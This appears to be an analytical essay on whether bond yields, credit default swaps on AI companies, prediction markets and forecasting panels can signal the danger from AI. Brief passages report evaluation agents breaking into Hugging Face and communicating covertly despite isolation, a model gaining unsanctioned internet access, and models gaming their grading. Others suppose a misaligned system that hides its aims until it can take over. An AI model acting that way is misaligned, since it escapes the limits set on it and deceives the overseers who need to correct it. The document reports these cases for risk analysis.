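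Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron focus instead on the government's finances. Faster growth from AI would raise tax revenue, making it easier for the US to repay its debts and its bonds safer to hold. If so, the cost of insuring US government debt should fall after good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that cost, as measured by five-year CDS, although yields on five-year bonds did fall. This is evidence against the fiscal explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the main fear about US debt may be inflation, which doesn't trigger a CDS payout.

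Building on the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, Daniel Björkegren compared closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This may fit the inequality explanations best, because closed models keep more of the profit in a few companies while open ones spread the benefits. It is harder to reconcile with the fiscal explanation, since growth from open models should also bring in tax. Yet Andrews and Farboodi got results similar to their original ones when they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open at the time, so the contrast needs more testing.

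None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after faster releases but did not rise after slower ones. The slower releases may not have been bad news. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and its forecasters have consistently put the chance above 95% since autumn 2023. That probability rose around three of the 13 slower releases and fell around one.

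The study gives good reason to think that bond investors pay attention to AI progress. It can't show whether that progress frightens them, because yields could fall if investors feared for their wages, felt richer or became less worried about extinction. An alarm based on real interest rates would need a threshold and a rule for whether rising or falling rates signal danger, and economists don't agree on the direction.

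### Share prices

Share prices of AI companies are even harder to use as a measure of danger than bond yields, although they attract more attention. Chow and colleagues argue that high prices for chipmakers, or for Google's parent, Alphabet, can reflect only the expectation that AI will be both profitable and safe, because a company earns nothing for its owners if no people are left.

Good news about growth does not even have to raise share prices, because it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. A standard formula divides a share's yearly dividend by the difference between the return that investors require and the growth of the dividend:

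- share price = dividend / (required return − dividend growth)

If investors require 7% and dividends grow by 2%, a share costs 20 times its dividend. If growth rises to 3%, a curvature of 2 means the required return rises by 2 percentage points to 9%, and the price falls to 16.7 times the dividend. A permanent extinction risk of 2.2% a year, with growth still at 2%, would lower the price to 13.9 times the dividend. A fall in share prices could therefore mean that investors expect faster growth, fear extinction or have lost confidence in AI profits.

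In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips used by several AI developers, moved much around model releases. News about a company itself can move its shares far more. On 23 November 2026 Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% after its board reappointed Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The company's CDS spread reached a record two days later. Shareholders welcomed Huang's return while traders in the company's debt sought more protection against default, and neither price had much to do with whether AI is dangerous.

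### Credit default swaps on AI companies

AI companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and in 2026 the cost of insuring their debts became a widely watched market signal. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported on 15 October that the cost of insuring US technology debt had reached a record high. According to DiMauro's *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (2026), investors were buying credit default swaps (CDS) on heavily indebted companies, including CoreWeave and Oracle.

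CoreWeave rents computing power to AI developers and has taken on more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations. The spread on its five-year credit default swaps passed 1,000 basis points in October, a level that an S&P Global analyst called a general sign of credit distress, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026). Its shares fell by 25% in a week. Management replied that the company's $104 billion order backlog could cover its debts, but part of that money depended on CoreWeave delivering the services and having enough capacity, according to *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (EconoTimes, 2026).

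CoreWeave's CDS spread set new records in the last week of November. Another Chinese report, 金融界's *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (2026), put the yield on the company's 2031 bonds above 17% on 24 November. The next day, the CDS spread had its largest rise on record. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gave a noticeably lower figure for the same day.

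Credit default swap spreads on Oracle, a much larger software company that has moved into building data centres, also set a series of records. In *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, 赵 linked the July record to Oracle's negative cash flow and a cut in its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The spread jumped again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

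The default probabilities in the table use the simple hazard-rate formula and the usual 40% recovery.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Five-year spread | Implied default within 5 years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Oracle | 198 bp | 15% | 赵 |
| Mid-October | CoreWeave | 1,038 bp, after a peak above 1,140 | 58%, after a peak of 61% | Owen |
| 24 November | CoreWeave | above 1,200 bp | at least 63% | 金融界 |
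| 24 November | Oracle | 356 bp | 26% | 金融界 |
| 25 November | CoreWeave | 1,314 bp | 67% | Prior |
| 25 November | CoreWeave | up to 1,534 bp | 72% | 东方财富网 |
| 4 December | Oracle | 385 bp | 27% | BriefTea |

The two figures for CoreWeave's spread on 25 November may differ because Prior's comes from earlier in the day or from another data provider. The higher figure, from the data company ICE, was the day's peak, after a rise of 209 basis points. The spread must therefore have started from about 1,325, close to the 1,314 that Prior reports.

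The difference also shrinks when the spreads are converted to upfront payments. With a fixed premium of 500 basis points and no interest, the two spreads correspond to about 25 and 29 points. On the worst day for Credit Suisse, a single dealer's buying and selling prices were as much as 10 points apart.

How much creditors would recover in a default matters more than which quote is right. At the end of November, banks were preparing to sell a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, while its 2031 bonds yielded about 18%. The loan is secured on computer chips and a contract with Meta, which its lenders could claim if CoreWeave defaulted. Pledging assets in this way leaves less for ordinary bondholders. If traders expected those bondholders to recover only 20%, the record spread would imply a 62% chance of default instead of 72%. Both figures are risk-neutral, so they probably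 overstate the real chance.

In December, Oracle's spread was slightly higher than the 376 basis points Lehman's was at less than four weeks before Lehman went bankrupt. Oracle was not necessarily as close to failure, because Lehman had to renew much of its funding every day, while a company that has borrowed through long-term bonds can lose investors' confidence for months without running out of cash.

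### What these spreads measure

CDS on AI companies measure whether the companies can pay their debts. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue grew by 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but it paid $846 million in interest and lost $709 million. Traders could be fully confident in the technology and still doubt that revenue would arrive in time to pay the debts. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. Those companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly twice as high.

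A company is therefore most likely to default if AI disappoints, whereas many of the worst dangers would come from AI that works extremely well. Suppose a data-centre company has a 20% chance of default if AI progress is slow and a 2% chance if it is fast, while the chance of someone building a dangerous system is 1% with slow progress and 10% with fast progress. If investors think the two speeds are equally likely, the chance of default is 11% and the chance of a dangerous system is 5.5%. If new evidence then makes fast progress 90% likely, the chance of a dangerous system rises to 9.1%, but the chance of default falls to 3.8%, which would reduce the company's CDS spread by about two-thirds.

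A misaligned system could also be very profitable for years. If it did its customers' work well while hiding its other aims, revenue would grow and the company would pay its debts on time. The company's CDS spread would stay low because a CDS pays out only on default, and even an insolvent bank doesn't default while it keeps paying its bills. The bank's losses would eventually reach its creditors, but most of the harm from a misaligned system might fall on people who never lent the company anything.

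The risk of extinction does not affect a CDS spread, just as interest rates do not in the simple CDS formula, because the chance that nobody will be alive to pay or collect reduces the value of the premiums and the payout by the same proportion. In theory, the spread would be the same whether traders put the yearly risk of extinction at zero or 10%, provided they saw the same risk of default if humanity survives.

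Some dangers from AI could still affect these spreads. After an accident, a company might face lawsuits large enough to threaten its ability to repay its debts, or a government might order it to shut down its data centres. The spread would then depend on how courts and regulators reacted. If a government stopped the training of powerful models to prevent a catastrophe, data-centre companies would lose business and their spreads would probably jump, even though the danger had fallen.

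## Prediction markets on AI catastrophe

Interest rates and CDS on AI companies reflect danger from AI only indirectly. A prediction market can instead offer a contract that pays if a named disaster happens. Such a contract could work for an accident that leaves most people alive, but not for human extinction.

### How a price becomes a probability

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. If it costs 15 cents, people usually take that to mean traders see a 15% chance. Fortune reports that during a weekend of false rumours about President Trump's health, the chance of Vice President JD Vance taking office by the end of the year reached 15% on the exchange Kalshi. A bet of $15 would have paid $100.

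Someone who thought the real chance was 5% could have bought a "No" contract for 85 cents and expected 95 cents back on average. Someone who thought it was 25% would have bought "Yes". The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. The implied probability is risk-neutral, like the one implied by a CDS spread.

This reasoning assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner if the event happens as it is otherwise.

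### Why nobody should buy a contract on extinction

Suppose a trader believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2035, and can buy a contract that pays $1 if it does.

| | Everyone is dead (20%) | People survive (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" contract | $1, but nobody can collect it | $0 |
| "No" contract | $0, but money has no use | $1 |

"Yes" is worthless to a trader whether or not extinction happens. "No" pays in every future in which the trader can spend money, so it is as good as a safe bond. A trader who put the chance of extinction at 1% would therefore value each contract the same as one who put it at 60%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that this pushes traders towards "No", so the price of "Yes" would be low whatever they believed.

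The long wait for payment makes trading even less attractive. At 4% interest, $1 in nine years is worth 70 cents today, so a buyer should pay at most 70 cents for "No". The two sides must together put up a full dollar to cover the payout, but by the same reasoning nobody should pay anything for "Yes". If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would trade. People who do buy "Yes" may want to make a point, or, like those who bet on rising interest rates, they may hope to sell at a profit once others become frightened.

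Waiting also distorts prices for disasters that people survive. Suppose the same trader sees a 20% chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people by the end of 2035. "Yes" is worth 20% of 70 cents, or 14 cents, and "No" is worth 56 cents. If "Yes" trades between 14 and 44 cents, both contracts cost more than they are worth to this trader, who has no reason to correct the price. An exchange can narrow that range by paying interest on the money it holds.

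Contracts with short deadlines still need people to trade them. Kalshi and Polymarket handle billions of dollars a month, but most of that money is bet on sports, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues that a question attracts traders only once it has become a big story, so these markets are better at following known risks than detecting new ones. Kalshi's markets on Covid averaged only $8,000. With so little to win, an expert has no financial reason to spend a week on research.

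### Contracts on pauses, laws and disasters

Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Manifold uses play money called mana.

In December 2024, Kalshi opened a contract that pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. The *New York Times* has to confirm the pause. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* records total trading of $27,258 by February 2026. One trader called the question weird, arguing that companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns.

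In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause seems to fit the wording of ClearMarket's contract *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, which was priced at 10% in early June. One surprise doesn't prove the price was wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

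Nine days after OpenAI's pause ended, Polymarket traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Such a price is hard to read as a measure of danger, because it could rise if a company found something alarming in its models or if its managers became more careful. A pause would also probably make an accident less likely.

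Other Polymarket contracts depend on what the US government does. One, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, would pay if a new federal law banned the creation or release of certain AI systems, or limited how developers can train them. Orrery's *The market moved* lists a contract on whether the government will remove public access to another Anthropic model.

The contracts that most directly concern AI catastrophe are on Manifold. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves "yes" only if there is a documented case in 2026 of an AI system escaping control and directly causing more than $100 million of damage. In a much busier market, listed in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, traders bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100.

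| Event | Money | Price in 2026 | Activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four AI companies pauses research for safety before 2027 | Real | 10% in early June | $4 traded in a day | ClearMarket |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October | Real | 40% on 10 October | | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Federal law restricts AI systems or training before 2027 | Real | 30% | $98,190 traded | Polymarket |
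| US government removes access to another Anthropic model in 2026 | Real | 31% in early July | $10,400 traded | Orrery |
| Uncontrolled AI causes over $100 million of damage in 2026 | Play | 25% in May | 26 traders | Manifold |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Play | 14% in June | 814 traders | Accrue |

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* presents several more markets on Manifold, including one on how AI would kill everyone. The favourite answer was that AI would gradually take over resources. A commenter called such markets "mana-weighted polls" because traders can't benefit from being right.

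Their prices can also contradict one another. A commenter on Manifold noticed that extinction from any cause was priced lower than extinction caused by AI, which is impossible if both prices are probabilities. If the prices were 4 and 6 cents in a real-money market, buying "Yes" on any cause and "No" on AI would cost 98 cents and pay at least $1. But a profit of 2 cents after several years is too small to attract anyone, so the contradiction could last.

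### Did any price move before the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The recorded prices of these contracts gave no clear warning of it. Manifold's contract on $100 million of damage rose from 22% in April to 25% in May, but gained only three traders. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed Kalshi's pause contract at 13% around 8 June, up from 10% in early June, but a few dollars of trading could have caused that rise. All these prices were recorded weeks before the break-in, so they could have moved later.

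Neither contract would have paid on the break-in alone, since one required enormous damage and the other a pause. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) was a closer match, but it opened only after the break-in. It concerns whether the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fourteen forecasters, with no money at stake, put the chance of confirmation at 7%.

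Prediction markets can move before AI news breaks when someone knows what is coming. Sixteen newly funded Polymarket accounts made about $350,000 by betting on Jensen Huang's November return to Nvidia before it happened, according to an analytics firm cited in The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026). Public records confirm individual bets but don't show that the bettors had inside information.

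Several people usually know about a board's decision before it becomes public. It is less clear who could have known about the break-in early enough to bet on it. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Kalshi also bars anyone with important non-public information from trading its pause contract, so employees who see an alarming test result are not allowed to trade on it.

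### A 6% chance of what?

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket put the chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) read this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December", but a "No" contract also pays if AI shares fall sharply without meeting the contract's definition of a burst bubble.

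The contract requires an "industry downturn". According to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, the outcome depended on how one data company, Silicondata, defined a downturn. But the rules quoted on a copy of Polymarket's page rely mainly on official information from companies and stock exchanges, backed by a consensus of credible reporting.

Other bets on the same idea use very different tests. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* would pay if seven large technology stocks fell at least 20% from their peak and stayed down during a three-month period. It would also pay after a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 share index that the financial press blamed on an AI bubble. In December 2025 its price was 45%. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, chose company revenues and required at least two of these three results:

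- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000, a bet that breaks even at a 17% chance of a crash. A 25% fall in technology shares could trigger a payout on Manifold without affecting this bet. OpenAI's revenue was roughly $13 billion in 2025, so it would have to fall by almost 90% to meet the first condition. The bets were made at different times, so their different rules explain only part of the gap between 6%, 17% and 45%.

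Polymarket's price fell by 70%, from 20.4% on 16 June to 6% on 10 October, but the passing of time explains much of the fall. The market had 198 days left on the first date and 82 on the second. If the daily risk had stayed the same, the price would have fallen to about 9%. The lower price of 6% implies that traders thought the daily risk had fallen by about a third.

24/7 Wall St. gave the price extra weight because traders had bet real money. They had traded $2.29 million by June, but the contracts still open were worth only $85,000, and the market had about $15,000 of liquidity for new orders.

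### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way for people to profit from correctly fearing a catastrophe, by trading tickets to refuges where some might survive it. The essay *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* discusses the idea. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to let betting markets guide policy, and xrisks are existential risks, such as human extinction.) A ticket holder's winnings are a place in the shelter. Ignoring other reasons to own one, a ticket should be worth:

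- ticket price = chance of disaster × chance that the refuge saves the holder × value of being saved

Suppose a one-year ticket to a refuge costs $1,000, the refuge would save ticket holders in half of all disasters, and buyers value being saved at $5 million. The price then implies a 0.04% chance of disaster that year. If the refuge would save them in only one disaster in twenty, the same price implies a 0.4% chance.

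An AI system capable of killing everyone else might also find the refuge, so the chance that the refuge works is about as uncertain as the chance of disaster. The refuge's operators might also turn ticket holders away. Changes in the ticket price would be easier to interpret than its level, but news that AI had become more dangerous could make disaster seem more likely and the refuge less valuable.

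### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Another solution is for the person who doubts the danger to pay now and the pessimist to repay more later if people are still alive. In 2024 a donor made such a bet with Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought AI might kill everyone within a few years. The donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to the donor or an organisation the donor chooses.

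Ignoring interest, these terms break even at a 50% chance of extinction. If the donor could have earned 5% a year above inflation, the €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by the end of 2027, which would lower the break-even chance to 40%.

Critics pointed out that a loan would be cheaper than the bet and would also not have to be repaid after extinction. Colbourn could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year and would then owe about €14,200 if the world survived, much less than under the bet. He replied that he lacked the stable income needed for a bank loan, and that he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. Because he was also paying for publicity, little can be inferred from the terms of the bet about the probability he had in mind.

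The donor also has to trust Colbourn to repay. Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house as security would probably be unenforceable. Locking up the repayment would defeat the purpose, because the pessimist wants to use the money now. The donor expected to receive about 90% of the potential benefit. A donor would ask a less trusted borrower for a larger repayment, and an outsider couldn't tell how much of it reflected fear of extinction rather than fear of being cheated.

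### When being wrong costs nothing for decades

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* mainly objects that people rarely lose money in prediction markets for underestimating unlikely disasters. Someone who overestimates the risk keeps losing money, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens. The paper considers uncollectable winnings a lesser problem, because many catastrophes would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone.

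Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, but the market price implies 0.2%. A trader who knows the true chance and buys "Yes" every year has an 82% chance of losing every bet for 20 years. By then the trader may have run out of money or patience, and those who bet on "No" will look like the better forecasters.

A partial answer is to judge traders on many unlikely events. Among 300 unrelated events with a 1% chance each, about three should happen, which is enough to identify a trader who thinks they never do. But skill at pricing floods and epidemics may not carry over to AI.

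The essay proposes a market in near misses, such as asteroids passing inside the Moon's orbit, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, or nuclear and biotech accidents. These happen often enough for optimists to lose money as well as pessimists. AI break-ins like the one at Hugging Face could serve the same purpose.

A related proposal is to trade contracts on AI disasters of different sizes and extend the pattern to extinction. Deaths from wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by about the same number. Suppose, ignoring interest, that contracts put the chance of an AI disaster by 2035 at 20% for at least 1,000 deaths and 10% for at least 10,000. Each tenfold increase then halves the chance. Going from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion takes 6.9 such steps, so:

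- chance of extinction = 20% × 0.5^6.9 = 0.17%

If the contract for 10,000 deaths cost 12 cents instead of 10, the estimate would be 0.6%, and at 8 cents it would be 0.04%. A move of a few cents in a thin market could therefore change the estimate about fifteenfold.

A misaligned AI system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to win might cause no medium-sized disasters before a catastrophe. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a Metaculus question on whether an extreme disaster caused by AI would wipe out most of humanity. The overall estimate was 50%, but the lower and upper quantiles of the forecasts were 15% and 87.5%. A contract on smaller disasters can't settle that disagreement. Governments could also act on the contract's price and change the risk it was meant to measure, as can happen when bank supervisors respond to share prices.

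### Forecasting panels and expert warnings

A forecasting panel avoids the payoff problem by asking people for probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, most of whom had strong records on shorter-term questions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Manifold's price of 14% in June 2026 is far higher than either, but the dates and the people differ, and Manifold's traders had little to gain from accuracy.

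The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for long-range questions it scored people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. This rewards careful thought if the others are well informed, but it also rewards people for making the same mistakes as the others. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 had probably cost around $60 million. The experts' median of $65 million was much closer. This was only one question, but it bears directly on how fast AI was advancing.

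Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In surveys of the public connected with the tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. A real-money market could correct such an inconsistency for an ordinary event, but not for extinction.

The institute asked a newer panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026).

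These views conflict less directly than the dates suggest. AI could take over without being better than people at every job, and a takeover might leave people alive. Christiano gave no number in that warning, so nobody could score it as a forecast. His reason for it was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can look for that behaviour in today's models without waiting to see whether a takeover happens.
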